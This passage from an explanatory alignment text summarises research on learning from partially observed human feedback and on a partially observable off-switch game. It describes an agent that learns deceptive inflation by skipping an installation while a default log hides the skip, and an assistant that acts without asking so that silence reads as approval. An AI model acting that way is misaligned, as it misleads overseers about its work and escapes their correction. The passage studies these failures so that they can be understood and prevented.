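
Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse that mistake for explicit comparisons. The person sees only some of what happens in each run and forms a belief about the rest. They then choose by the Boltzmann rule, using the run's apparent value, which is its average value over everything they think may have happened. A standard learner assumes that they saw it all, and so learns to maximise apparent value instead of true value. The paper defines two errors:

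overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

It uses them to define two failures, both measured against the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's behaviour has a higher apparent value, and the person overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the person underestimates the agent's behaviour less on average, but its true value is lower.

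Suppose that what the person sees is fully determined by what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that the behaviour that looks best to the person must show at least one of the two failures if it looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse.

In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the person sees only a log. The default log contains no record of the second installation if it succeeds or if the agent skips it. The agent can instead produce a detailed log, which the person would rather not read. The best behaviour is to install both pieces of software with the default log.

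| Person's belief that an empty log means success | What the standard learner does | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Skips the installation | Both |
| 10% | Installs with a detailed log | Overjustification |

The published errors imply that a quiet success is worth 5 points more than skipping, so a skipped installation looks worth 4.5 points to the trusting person. An honest attempt looks worse because it fails half the time, and the log then shows the error.

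When the learner knew the person's beliefs and took them into account, it chose the default log in both cases. In general, knowing the person's beliefs is enough if any two reward functions that rank runs differently would lead the person to make different choices. This condition holds in the example above but fails in a similar one where two ways of succeeding, one worse than the other, leave the same log. The person's choices then reveal only an average value for the two.

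Lang and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. The problem also disappears if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, but the paper calls this unrealistic.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even when a robot knows the reward function, the person may lack relevant facts. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, a person and an assistant each receive a private observation of the situation. They then play the same one-move game as before, and both receive the same payoff.

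In the file-deletion example described earlier, the pair did best if the assistant asked about only one kind of code. Garber and colleagues give a variant in which asking becomes less worthwhile when the person is better informed. The person's operating system is now equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The assistant's code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the assistant sees which it is.

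| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the person knows only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask. The person says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, and the pair earn 1 point on average. If the person knows the full version, always asking earns 1.17 points on average, but the pair can earn 1.33 if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The person can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so they refuse only on version 1.0, where running it would lose 5 points.

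Always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observation reveals nothing about the situation beyond what the person's own observation reveals, or if the assistant can first tell the person everything it has seen. But if the assistant can share only part of what it has seen, more communication can lead to less waiting. The paper constructs cases where letting the assistant send one extra message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

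These results assume that the person is rational, that asking does not lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoff may not include everything the person cares about. If the person also values being asked, the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one they prefer.

Even the best plan in the example produces a misleading silence. On version 1.1, the assistant runs type A code without asking and loses 2 points. The person doesn't object because the assistant never gave them the chance, and a learner that counted this silence as approval would conclude that the code had helped.
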